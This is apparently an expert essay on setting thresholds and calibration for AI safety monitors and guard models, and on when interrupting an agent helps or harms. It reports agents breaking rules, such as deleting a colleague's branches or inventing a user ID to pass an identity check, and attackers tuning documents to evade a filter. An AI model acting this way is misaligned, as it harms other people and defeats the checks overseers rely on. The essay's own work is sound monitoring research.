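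The question should describe the harm and what the block does to a harmless user, and it should give numbers of cases instead of rates. Rates can mislead because, for the coding monitor, one percentage point of TPR is one harmful output, while one percentage point of FPR is 999 harmless ones. People who can't give a number may find it easier to choose between two settings. Someone who prefers catching 50 harmful outputs with 999 false flags to catching 30 with 222 accepts about 39 extra false flags per extra catch, so their *w* is at most 1/39.

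A rough idea of which error is worse, which Smits suggests is enough to choose a threshold, is usually not enough for rare harms. If we know only that a missed deletion is worse than a needless block, the coding monitor's threshold could be anywhere below 50%, and the monitor could flag six outputs or nearly all of them.

The answer also depends on who is asked. In medicine, the same patient usually suffers either the unnecessary biopsy or the missed cancer, so it makes sense to ask that patient. With an AI monitor, false blocks and misses often harm different people. In the branch-deletion incident, the user waits when the monitor blocks an action needlessly, but colleagues may lose work when it misses something. The victim of a phishing email isn't a customer of the company whose model wrote it. A developer who considers only lost subscriptions and legal liability may undervalue the harm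 to either group. If users would accept five false blocks per catch and potential victims would accept 500, the thresholds are about 17% and 0.2%. Averaging them would hide the disagreement, so it is better to show both on the decision curve and let someone accountable choose.

A single threshold rarely suits every use of a score. Suppose three interventions would each save 40 hours on a true flag. An automated check that delays harmless work by one minute should start at a probability of about 0.04%, a block that wastes two hours at 4.8%, and a suspension that wastes 20 hours at 33%. The threshold also depends on the harm prevented. If the block saved only four hours because the damage was easy to repair, its threshold would rise to 33%. Kumar and Sahaym set a separate harm ratio for each deployment and tie it to the route a query takes through the system, so that nothing in a document can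 change it. Otherwise, an attacker could label a malicious document as low-stakes to get a more lenient threshold.

### Catastrophic harm

The main objection to this approach is that some harms are too large for an exchange rate to be useful. If one true flag might prevent a pandemic, its benefit is so large that *w* is close to zero, and the formula seems to imply blocking everything.

Suppose one request in a million comes from someone who could use the answer to help cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, and a false block costs $1. If blocking that request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, a true flag is worth $1 billion. Blocking a million requests then costs about $1 million and saves $1 billion on average. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, a true flag is worth only $1,000, and blocking everything costs a thousand times what it saves. Nobody can measure which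 chance is closer to the truth. Averaging the two doesn't help much, because even a 1% weight on the higher one makes a true flag worth about $10 million, enough to justify blocking everything.

A calibrated monitor has this problem too. At an exchange rate of one to a million, the coding monitor would flag about 96% of harmless outputs. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, got a similar result in practice when they set a language model's threshold to avoid missing prompt-injection attacks. The model missed none of the attacks in the tuning data, and flagged 98.6% of the harmless inputs.

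A high penalty for missing harm favours blocking everything only when it is large enough to outweigh the rarity of the harm. Lan and colleagues use an illustrative penalty of 100 for a miss and 1 for a false block. In their test data, 88% of inputs were attacks, so blocking everything would incur an average penalty of only about 0.12 per input. If 0.1% were attacks, blocking everything would average about 1 per input, while allowing everything would average 0.1.

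The cost of each false block also rises as the service blocks more users. The $1 figure may be reasonable for an occasional refusal, but a service that refuses everyone is worthless, and some of the people it refuses may be working on vaccines. The benefit of a true flag falls if attackers can use another model. Both effects are reasons not to block everything, but neither determines the value of *w*.

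One reply is to set upper and lower limits on the exchange rate and check whether the decision changes between them. This worked for ADNEX because the highest exchange rate clinicians gave was only about 13 times the lowest. In the catastrophe example, the estimates differ by a factor of a million and the best policy ranges from blocking nothing to blocking everything, so whoever sets the upper limit on the benefit effectively decides the policy.

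Another option is to use a milder intervention for most flags, such as a second check or a weaker model, and block only the most suspicious requests. Anthropic did something like this when it rerouted almost all biology queries at the launch of Fable 5. A low threshold then affects many people, but only slightly. However, a determined attacker may get past the milder measure, and a second check needs its own threshold, which also has to be chosen. Lan and colleagues blocked some inputs, allowed others, and sent uncertain ones to the cautious language model described above. To keep misses within 1%, they had to send more than 91.8% of all inputs to that model, and the combined system still blocked at least 40% of harmless inputs.

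A developer can also cap the FPR and catch as much as possible within the cap. This keeps the service usable, and the cap implies a price for a pandemic without anyone having to set one. If a monitor ranked requests in the catastrophe example as well as the coding monitor ranks commands, a 1% cap would value a true flag at about $67,000 and let half of the dangerous requests through. The cap doesn't show whether that is acceptable, but the developer can publish the implied figure so that outsiders can dispute it.

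## Why can a threshold fail while the ranking holds?

A developer who sets a threshold of 4.8% compares every new score with that number. If all the scores later rise or fall together, their order and the AUROC stay the same, but the monitor flags more or fewer cases. A calibrated monitor can't do worse on average than flagging everything or nothing, but that guarantee holds only while cases scored 4.8% have a 4.8% chance of harm.

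### Reliability plots and expected calibration error

To check calibration, the developer can sort labelled cases into bins by score and draw a reliability plot, which shows each bin's share of harmful cases against its average score. If the scores are calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. The monitor overstates the risk in bins below the diagonal and understates it in bins above. Here is an invented example with 10,000 cases.

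| Scores in the bin | Cases | Average score | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 9,000 | 2% | 1% |
| 10–50% | 700 | 25% | 10% |
| 50–100% | 300 | 80% | 40% |

All three points are below the diagonal, so this monitor overstates the risk throughout. It may still rank cases very well, because harm becomes more common as the score rises.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

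ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share harmful − average score|

In the example, the gaps are 1, 15 and 40 percentage points, and the ECE is about 3.2 points. The 40-point gap adds only 1.2 points because it occurs at high scores, which only 3% of cases receive. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also describes the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap, here 40 points.

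When harm is rare, a low ECE is weak evidence that a threshold will work, because most scores are close to zero and so are most gaps between predicted and observed risk. If the coding monitor overstated the odds of harm tenfold, its ECE would be only about 0.7 percentage points, but its net benefit at a threshold of 4.8% would be −91. A useless monitor that scored every output zero would have an even lower ECE, 0.1 percentage points. The decision depends on the part of the calibration plot around the threshold.

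Papers on classifiers often calculate ECE slightly differently, by grouping cases by the model's confidence in the label it chose and comparing that confidence with its accuracy. A case with a 5% score for harm then counts as 95% confidence in "safe", and goes into the same bin as a case with a 95% score for harm. A monitor that overstates the probability of harm is underconfident about the first case and overconfident about the second, so the two errors can partly cancel.

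### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks are often overconfident. Part of the reason seems to be that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. The remedy that worked best in most of their tests was temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a number *T* before converting them to probabilities. With two labels, this amounts to

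new log odds = old log odds / *T*

A *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 50%, and a *T* below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 100%. The developer chooses the *T* that best fits a set of labelled cases. In one image classifier, this adjustment reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

When *T* is 2, the new odds are the square root of the old odds.

| Original score | Score after scaling | Flagged at 4.8% before | Flagged at 4.8% after |
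|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1% | no | no |
| 0.5% | 6.6% | no | yes |
| 2% | 12.5% | no | yes |
| 10% | 25% | yes | yes |
| 90% | 75% | yes | yes |

The cases are in the same order in both columns of scores, so the AUROC is the same. But the monitor now flags every case that originally scored above about 0.25%. If the developer used a threshold of 80% instead, the last case would go from flagged to unflagged.

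*UniGuard* (2026), a paper on guard models, notes that temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted class. That is true at a threshold of 50%, because scaling leaves a score of 50% unchanged. At any other threshold, scaling can change which cases are flagged, and the new flags are an improvement only if the original scores were too extreme. The coding monitor's scores are already accurate, so a temperature of 2 would increase its false flags from 222 to about 6,000 and reduce its net benefit from +19 to about −220.

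### Correcting for the base rate

Suppose a developer calibrates a guard on a test set in which half the cases are harmful. Among the cases the guard scores at 90%, nine are harmful for every harmless one. Because the set contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, a harmful case is nine times as likely as a harmless one to get that score.

If 1 in 1,000 cases is harmful in deployment, there are 999 harmless cases for each harmful one. The odds that this case is harmful are therefore 9 to 999, or 1 to 111, which is a probability of about 0.9%. The general formula is

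new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

where the prior odds are *b*/(1 − *b*) for a base rate of *b*. In the example, the old prior odds are 1 and the new ones are 1/999.

Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because a score of 90% stays above 50% at any temperature. The correction requires a method that can also shift all the log odds by the same amount. Platt scaling, which Guo and colleagues describe as the more general method, does this by fitting an offset as well as a slope.

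The developer can move the threshold instead of correcting the scores. The new threshold would be about 98%, the uncorrected score that corresponds to a corrected probability of 4.8%. If the coding monitor's scores came from a test set in which half the outputs were harmful, and the developer compared the uncorrected scores with 4.8%, the monitor would flag about 55,000 of 100,000 outputs, and its net benefit would be about −2,650.

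The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the base rate. If 1 in 100 cases were harmful, the same score of 90% would correspond to an 8.3% probability of harm, and the developer should flag the case at a threshold of 4.8%. If 1 in 10,000 were harmful, the probability would be 0.09%, which is below that threshold. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Safety Reconstructed* that the real ratio is often unknown. Their guard, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well a text fits the labels "unsafe" and "safe", then converts the result to a probability by assuming that both labels are equally common. A developer with a better estimate of the base rate could use it in that conversion.

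The formula also assumes that harmful and harmless cases each score as they did in the test set, and that only their proportions have changed. If the harmless traffic includes much more security work than the test set did, harmless cases might be ten times as likely to score 90%. The true probability would then be about 0.09% instead of 0.9%, and the formula would not reveal the error.

The base rate can vary a lot even within a single study. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their document scorer on data in which 34% of the documents were planted, then tested it on data where the share ranged from 9% to 75%. If the assumption held, a document with a score of 50% should have had about a 16% chance of being planted at the lowest share and an 85% chance at the highest.

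### The two prostate cancer models

The two prostate models with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.61 are the Sunnybrook and PCPT risk calculators. *Prospective multi-institutional study evaluating the performance of prostate cancer risk calculators* compared them on 2,130 men who had biopsies at five centres. Sunnybrook ranked the men better but was miscalibrated.

According to *Decision curve analysis*, neither model had a higher net benefit than giving every man a biopsy unless the threshold probability was above 30%. Few men would require a cancer risk that high before agreeing to a biopsy, so Sunnybrook's better ranking was of little practical use.

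Recalibrating Sunnybrook would have stopped it from doing net harm, but probably wouldn't have made it useful at a threshold of 10%. About 41% of the men had cancer, and a calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.67 can't put many of them far below that average. If the scores of men with and without cancer are normally distributed with the same spread, such a model would put only about 3 men in 1,000 below 10% and spare them a biopsy. At a threshold of 30%, it would spare about a quarter of the men, which fits the decision curve.

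### Telling miscalibration from lost signal

Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change the ROC curve, so it can move a monitor to a better operating point only if the curve already contains one. To find out whether the problem is the threshold or the ranking, a developer can compare the miss rate at the deployed threshold with the miss rate at a threshold reset to give a fixed FPR.

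Kumar and Sahaym made this comparison for several document filters after changing the test documents. The table shows their own learned scorer, tested on medical documents, and RAGuard, a published filter they rebuilt, tested on general documents.

| Filter | AUROC | Miss rate at the deployed threshold | Miss rate at an FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scorer, before the change | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
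| Learned scorer, after the change | 0.953 | 98.6% | 32.1% |
| RAGuard, before the change | 0.953 | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| RAGuard, after the change | 0.758 | 76.3% | 79.6% |

After the change, the learned scorer let nearly every planted document through despite its high AUROC of 0.953. Its ECE was 47 percentage points. Resetting the threshold would catch about two thirds of the planted documents. The remaining 32% are a real loss of signal, since the scorer missed none at the same FPR before the change. RAGuard misses slightly more at an FPR of 5% than at its deployed threshold, where the FPR was about 6%, so recalibration would help it little.

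An FPR of 5% is useful for this diagnosis, but it may be a bad setting to deploy. Suppose the exchange rate is 1/20, so each false flag cancels 1/20 of a true one. If 1% of documents were planted, the reset scorer would have a net gain of about 4.3 true flags per 1,000 documents. If 0.1% were planted, it would have a net loss of about 1.8, and the developer would be better off keeping the broken threshold.

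Kumar and Sahaym also tried to fix the cutoff by setting it from the scores of genuine documents. In a variant of the learned scorer's test, this reduced the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0%, while the FPR rose by about 1.5 percentage points. After a more thorough change to the documents, the scorer's AUROC was 0.503, no better than chance, and the same fix reduced the miss rate by only about three percentage points.

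The inputs may still contain signal that a score is missing. A different type of model, trained on the same features as the learned scorer, missed no planted documents after the change shown in the table, so a developer could have recovered the loss by replacing the scorer. The replacement also failed after the more thorough change. Each test had only 40 questions, and Kumar and Sahaym don't propose their scorer as a defence. The tests are good evidence that such a collapse can happen, but they don't show how often it does.

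### How well calibrated are language-model guards?

Published measurements suggest that guards tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on 12 public datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of any guard was 14.4% for classifying prompts and 11.4% for classifying replies. For three of the four guards whose scores the paper plotted, most predictions had a confidence above 90%. On prompts designed to get around safety training, the guard WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%, so its probabilities were poorly calibrated even though it classified the prompts well.

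More recent guards show a similar gap. Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards and found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard ranked cases best, with an average area under the precision–recall curve of 0.941, but had an ECE of 13.8%. LLaDA-Guard had an area of 0.927 and the lowest ECE, 8.8%. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Qwen3Guard again ranked cases better but had a lower F1 than LLaDA-Guard at the default threshold of 50% (0.69 versus 0.78). Lek and colleagues also built LLaDA-Guard, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

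ECE also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Qwen3Guard's ECE was 3.2% on one set of replies and 26.9% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. None of these figures would apply to real traffic with a much lower base rate. ECE doesn't show whether a guard's predicted probabilities of harm are too high or too low.

Temperature scaling helped much less in Liu and colleagues' tests than in Guo and colleagues'. Guo and colleagues had assumed that the data used to fit the temperature came from the same distribution as the test data. Liu and colleagues usually lacked matching data, so they fitted each guard's temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%. For MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard on replies, average ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

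They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It measures the guard's bias towards "safe" or "unsafe" on a blank input, then adjusts later scores to cancel that bias. This reduced the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards tested, mostly by a small amount, but increased WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Because the correction can increase calibration error this much, it needs checking against labelled cases, which removes much of the advantage of not needing labelled data.

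Recalibration that preserves the order of scores cannot fix some errors. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) shows that guards can give quite different scores to paraphrases of the same text. If one wording scores 3% and another 60%, this kind of recalibration can bring the scores closer together, but the second will still be higher. The paper's remedy is to train the guard to be more consistent, and it reports that this also improved calibration.

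### What to recheck after a change

A change in traffic can alter both the base rate and the kinds of harmless cases that reach the monitor. In medicine, *Evaluating the PCPT risk calculator in ten international biopsy cohorts* (2012) found that the calculator's success varied greatly between groups of patients, most likely because clinics had different criteria for a biopsy and did different tests beforehand. Similarly, if a developer makes an AI monitor's first-stage filter stricter or looser, a different mix of cases reaches the monitor, even if users send the same requests.

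The threshold also needs rechecking when the monitored model is replaced, even if the monitor stays the same. Liu and colleagues tested guards on replies from ten models to prompts designed to get around safety training. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on replies from Qwen and 39.4% on replies from Zephyr. Some of these subsets were probably small, but the gap is wide enough to justify labeling fresh replies from the new model before trusting the old threshold.

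Changes in what users ask can affect a guard that is supposed to judge only replies. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe replies with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. With the unsafe prompts, the share of replies that Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points. The rise was 6 points for LLaDA-Guard and close to zero for two guards that use separate instructions for prompts and replies.

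Attackers may change their behaviour in response to the monitor. Kumar and Sahaym simulated an attacker who could learn which documents got through, and 97.7% of the attacker's documents passed their scorer. A threshold fitted to last month's attacks may therefore fail even if nothing else has changed.

Developers don't need labels to track the average score and the share of cases flagged. A calibrated monitor's average score equals the base rate, so a sudden shift in the average score or the share flagged is a reason to investigate. But a drop in flags could mean that attacks have stopped or that the monitor no longer detects them, and developers need labelled cases to tell which.

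The most informative cases to label are those scoring close to the threshold, where the share of harmful cases should match the threshold probability. If that probability is 4.8%, about 19 of 400 such cases should be harmful, but only about two would be if the monitor overstated the odds tenfold. The developer also needs to label some cases from well below the threshold, because attacks that lower the scores of harmful cases can put them there.

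## Does intervening on a correct flag help?

So far, every true flag in the coding example has saved 40 hours of work. But an agent may find a way around a block, and then a correct flag saves nothing.

To allow for this, a developer can credit the monitor with only those true flags that change the outcome. If they are a share *e* of all true flags, the formula becomes

net benefit = *e* × TPR × *b* − *w* × FPR × (1 − *b*)

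A case is then worth flagging when its odds of being harmful exceed *w*/*e* instead of *w*. If half of the blocks work, the required odds in the coding example double from 1/20 to 1/10, and the threshold probability rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. A developer who kept the old threshold would still get 30 true flags, but these would count as only 15, so the net benefit would fall from +19 to about +4. Moving the threshold to 9.1% would raise the net benefit to only about +6. If none of the blocks work, the developer should turn the monitor off, however well it ranks commands.

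A correct flag also helps little if the problem would have resolved without intervention. In *When to Intervene*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in 1,259 recorded runs of AI agents that browsed websites and edited documents. They found 1,403 errors, of which the agents corrected 725 (52%) without help, often within a few steps. One agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's site, noticed the mistake at the next step, and reopened the site three steps later. The share of errors corrected ranged from 33% for an agent doing web tasks to 66% for one of three agents working mostly with desktop applications, but the web recordings had no screenshots, which may have made recoveries harder to spot.

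An intervention could matter more for the other 678 errors. Duan and colleagues only studied recordings, so we can't tell from their data how many of these an intervention would have fixed. The agent may have been unable to correct some of them even with help. Waiting to see whether the agent recovers is also a bad idea when the error can't be undone. Deleted branches, for example, may be hard to restore, whereas text in the wrong box is easy to delete.

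### Recovery and disruption rates

An intervention can also turn a success into a failure, for instance when an agent abandons a correct answer because a monitor prompted it to reconsider. If the developer only wants the agent to finish more tasks, spoiling one task exactly cancels out rescuing another, so nobody needs to choose an exchange rate between them.

*Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of studies that change one part of an agent, defines three quantities for this situation:

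- The failure rate, *p*, is the share of tasks the agent fails without the intervention.
- The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of those would-be failures that the intervention rescues.
- The disruption rate, *d*, is the share of would-be successes that it spoils.

The intervention rescues a share *p* × *r* of all tasks and spoils a share (1 − *p*) × *d*. It raises the success rate if

*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *d*

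Adding *p* × *d* to both sides gives *p* × (*r* + *d*) > *d*, so the condition is

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

For example, the agent Qwen-3-8B answered 58 of 100 questions correctly on its own. When a monitor could interrupt it, it answered 7 of the other 42 correctly but got 11 of the original 58 wrong. The recovery rate was 7/42, or 17%, and the disruption rate was 11/58, or 19%. At those rates, the agent would have to fail more than 53% of questions for the interruptions to help. It failed only 42%, so the monitor reduced its correct answers from 58 to 54.

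The condition has the same form as the threshold probability, *w*/(1 + *w*), with *d*/*r* as the exchange rate. But *r* and *d* also reflect the monitor's accuracy, since a monitor that rarely interrupts successful runs can't spoil many of them. To separate accuracy from the effect of interrupting, suppose an intervention rescues 20% of the failing runs it interrupts and spoils 40% of the successful ones. One wrong interruption then cancels the benefit of two correct ones, so precision has to exceed 67%. A better monitor can reach that precision, but it can't improve how the agent responds to interruptions.

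Within a single set of results, the condition holds exactly when the rescued tasks outnumber the spoiled ones, so it is only arithmetic. It becomes a prediction when a developer measures *r* and *d* on a few tasks and assumes they will stay the same on the rest.

### A critic with an AUROC of 0.936

Researchers at a company tested this approach in a preprint from February 2026. They trained a critic, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to estimate whether an agent was likely to fail. It had an AUROC of 0.936 on test data, and a version with 14 billion parameters did no better, at 0.927. When the critic's estimate reached 0.6, the system either rolled back the agent's latest step or added a warning that the action might lead to failure.

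They tried this with three agents on three benchmarks. HotPotQA contains questions that require facts from several documents, GAIA contains tasks for a general assistant, and ALFWorld contains household chores in a simulated home described in text. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs, with and without temperature scaling of the critic's scores. A dash means there is no result.

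| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | Rollback | Rollback, scaled | Warning | Warning, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% | 36.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 12.2% | 14.4% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
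| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.0% | – | – |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 8.6% | 7.8% |

On HotPotQA, the same critic lowered MiniMax's score by at least 26 percentage points and left GLM's unchanged at best. The only clear improvements were on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, so there were few successes for an intervention to spoil. Even there, the evidence is weak. Qwen's largest gain, 2.8 points, has a p-value of 0.014, apparently uncorrected for testing several settings. Multiplying it by the number of settings in the table, four, gives 0.056.

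For Qwen on HotPotQA, the researchers tried six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, and none beat leaving the agent alone. The best reached 54%, compared with 57% without intervention. The figures are noisy, since the usual threshold of 0.6 gave 51% in this comparison but 54.7% in the main results, so the differences between thresholds may mean little.

Interrupting at random as often as the critic did gave 49%, almost the same as the critic's 51%. The researchers conclude that most of the harm came from interrupting the agent, regardless of which steps the critic chose. Another possible cause is that the critic predicted failure less well in live use than on its test data. In the run of 100 questions described above, the critic interrupted Qwen at least three times on 78 of them. Only 42 would have failed anyway, so Qwen was interrupted at least three times on at least 36 of the 58 questions it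 would have answered correctly. That is a surprisingly high false-alarm rate for an AUROC of 0.936, although one interruption may have led the agent to do something that triggered the next.

The researchers calculated what would have happened on HotPotQA if the system had predicted failures perfectly and intervened only in runs that were going to fail. No successful runs would have been disrupted, so the gain is *p* × *r*, which came to 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. A better critic could therefore have avoided the losses but couldn't have gained much, because these interventions rescued so few failing runs. Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have gained 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, respectively. That doubles the computation and also assumes perfect judgment, in this case about which result is better.

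*Component Replacement in LLM Agents* concludes that such studies don't establish that accurate monitoring is harmful in general. That seems right, since the experiment covered only two simple interventions and three agents. It does show that a high AUROC can accompany a large loss.

### How the interruptions did damage

In every spoiled run the researchers found, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. For example, Qwen immediately identified which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted, so the agent began a search, which set off another interruption. The agent used all 18 of its steps and never gave the answer. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax's runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

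Interruptions did help when the agent's first guess was wrong. When asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, Qwen first chose Carter. After three interruptions, it did more research and correctly changed its answer to Seals.

Waiting before intervening did not solve the problem. When the critic could act only after the fifth step, Qwen scored 53% on HotPotQA, still no better than without intervention. On ALFWorld, the same restriction removed Qwen's gain. Its success rate was 4.3% with late rollbacks and 5.8% with late warnings, compared with 5.8% without intervention.

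More detailed warnings had mixed results. In one comparison, the agent received a short explanation of what might be going wrong, written by its own model, instead of the standard warning. Qwen's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Temperature scaling affected the agents differently because the researchers fitted a separate temperature for each one. GLM's temperature was 8.81, so the critic's original score had to exceed about 97% to trigger an intervention. Interventions per task fell by 71%, from 2.50 to 0.73. MiniMax's temperature was 1.05, so the cutoff barely moved and interventions fell by only 3%. Having fewer interventions seemed to limit GLM's losses on GAIA, but its HotPotQA scores were slightly lower with scaling than without.

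### Testing the intervention on a small sample

The researchers suggest trying the intervention on about 50 tasks before turning it on. The developer would run each task with and without it, estimate *p*, *r* and *d*, and turn the intervention on only if *p* exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*) by a safe margin.

In their ALFWorld pilot, the intervention rescued 12% of failures and spoiled 56% of successes. The required failure rate was therefore 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the test favoured intervening. The predicted gain was

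0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5 percentage points. The direction was right, but the prediction was too optimistic. The researchers recommend scaled rollback for the pilot, and in the full ALFWorld runs that intervention gained 1.1 points for Qwen and 0.3 for GLM.

Fifty tasks are very few for this purpose. If each task runs once and 89% fail, a 12% recovery rate means about five rescued tasks. If the intervention had rescued three, the required failure rate would also have been about 89%, and the pilot couldn't have settled the question.

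Some of the apparent rescues and disruptions may also be due to chance. Keeping the better of two runs would have raised Qwen's HotPotQA score from 57% to 68%, which suggests that on about 11% of questions one attempt fails and the next succeeds without any intervention. Comparing two unrelated runs would then show a recovery rate of about 26% and a disruption rate of about 19% even if the intervention did nothing. Starting both runs from the same random seed removes some of this variation, but not the variation that arises after the runs diverge. A developer can check for this by running the pilot tasks a second time without the intervention and counting how many outcomes change.

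Recovery and disruption rates also don't transfer well from one kind of task to another. The researchers pooled HotPotQA and GAIA and report a recovery rate of 25% and a disruption rate of 15% for GLM. At those rates, intervening should help whenever GLM fails more than about 37% of the time. GLM failed 66% of GAIA tasks, but all four interventions made it worse there. The pooled rates also predict a gain for Qwen on GAIA, but it lost 4 to 10 points. There were only 30 GAIA tasks, so some of these losses could be due to chance. The counts behind the pooled rates are also puzzling. They include 234 failures and 89 successes for GLM, but its success rates on the two benchmarks imply about 148 failures and 242 successes.

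### Predicting the effect instead of the fault

Splitting a run in two at the moment of intervention gives a cleaner measure of rescues and disruptions. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, with another Qwen model on ALFWorld. They sometimes gave the agent a description of its surroundings that was two actions out of date. From the same point, one copy of the run continued as it was, and the other took an extra "look" action, which returned a current description. The agent always chose its most probable next output, so the two copies should have differed only because of the extra look.

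When the agent's information was already correct, the extra look turned failure into success on 2 of 106 tasks and success into failure on 6. When the information was outdated, those counts were 17 and 10. Even if a monitor had flagged every outdated description and nothing else, its interventions would therefore have made 10 tasks fail that would otherwise have succeeded. The net gain of 7 tasks, or 6.6 percentage points, could be due to chance. In a second group of 100 tasks, the net gain was 4 percentage points.

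In another test, Xiao and colleagues had the agent take the extra look but hid the description it returned. This still rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full version had rescued, so the extra look didn't help only by correcting the agent's information. They don't establish how else it helped, so it would be risky to assume that the intervention would work as well with a different agent.

They then built a router that predicts the effect of intervening. It estimates three probabilities: that the agent has received faulty information, that the task will succeed if the agent continues (*p*₀), and that it will succeed after an extra look (*p*₁). It takes the extra look only if the first probability is high, the task has some risk of failing, and the following score is at least zero:

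(1 − *p*₀) × *p*₁ − λ × *p*₀ × (1 − *p*₁)

The first term is large when the agent will probably fail alone and succeed with help, and the second is large in the opposite case. If λ is 1, the score is *p*₁ − *p*₀, the predicted gain in success. Xiao and colleagues set λ to 2, which makes the router less likely to intervene when that could disrupt a run that is going well.

The router raised success from 70.3% to 73.3% on 75 new tasks, each tested with correct, slightly outdated, more outdated and missing information. It rescued 11 tasks and spoiled 2. A simpler policy that only checked for faulty information, and intervened about as often, rescued 6 and spoiled none. The router's advantage was one percentage point, with a confidence interval from −0.67 to 2.67, so the experiment doesn't show that predicting the effect of an intervention works better than detecting faulty information.

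Faults were also far more common than they would be in most real use, occurring in three quarters of the test runs. The router never intervened in the 75 runs with correct information. That is encouraging, but a policy that interrupted 3% of such runs could easily have produced the same result by chance, and such runs might make up nearly all real traffic.

### When a failed task is the better outcome

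All these experiments measure success by whether the agent finishes the task. That is reasonable for simulated household chores, but it is misleading when the agent can finish a task by doing something harmful. If a monitor stops an agent from deleting a colleague's branches and the agent then gives up, the success rate falls even though the colleague is better off.

Suppose an agent completes 700 of 1,000 tasks, and in 10 of those 700 it takes a shortcut that leaves someone else with 41 hours of repairs. A monitor blocks all ten shortcuts, and those tasks fail. It also spoils 20 harmless tasks and rescues no task that would have failed. The success rate drops from 70% to 67%. If the user loses two hours on each of the 30 lost tasks, the monitor wastes 60 hours and saves 410 hours of repairs. Yet this monitor could never meet the condition on *p*, *r* and *d*, because with a recovery rate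 of zero the required failure rate is 100%.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested agents that handle airline bookings and shop orders for simulated customers, and divided the agents' successes into safe and unsafe ones. In an unsafe success, the agent reaches the customer's goal but breaks a rule on the way, for example by inventing a user ID to get past an identity check. Blocking that step might turn the success into a failure, which would count as a disruption if the evaluation measured only task success.

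Sah and colleagues also found that a block seldom leads the agent to finish the task safely. A second check by the same model intercepted rule-breaking actions in up to 94% of episodes, but safe successes stayed below 5% in most settings. After at least one block, the agent completed the task at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. These aren't recovery rates in the sense used above, because the study didn't compare the same episodes with and without blocking, and the blocked episodes may have been harder to begin with. The agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes).

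The blocks weren't final either. If the verifier rejected three attempts in a turn, the system let the third through so that the episode could continue. A developer whose main concern is preventing harm would want the episode to stop there instead.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) defends blocking because an agent can recover when a valid action is refused, while refusing a harmful one prevents irreversible damage. This is a good argument when the agent can in fact recover. In Claude Code's auto mode, a single denial usually just leads to a retry. But some agents, such as MiniMax on HotPotQA, recover badly from interruptions, and for them each false flag does more harm than a delay.

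For a monitor that prevents harm, the developer should therefore count prevented harms and spoiled tasks separately and weigh them against each other with an exchange rate. The share *e* in the first formula then refers to harm prevented. If a block stops the damage but the agent never finishes the task, the block still gets full credit for preventing harm, and the unfinished task counts as a spoiled task.

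### Predictions that come true because of the intervention

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients while ranking them better than it did before deployment. Developers therefore may not be able to detect a harmful intervention by watching for a drop in the monitor's accuracy after deployment.

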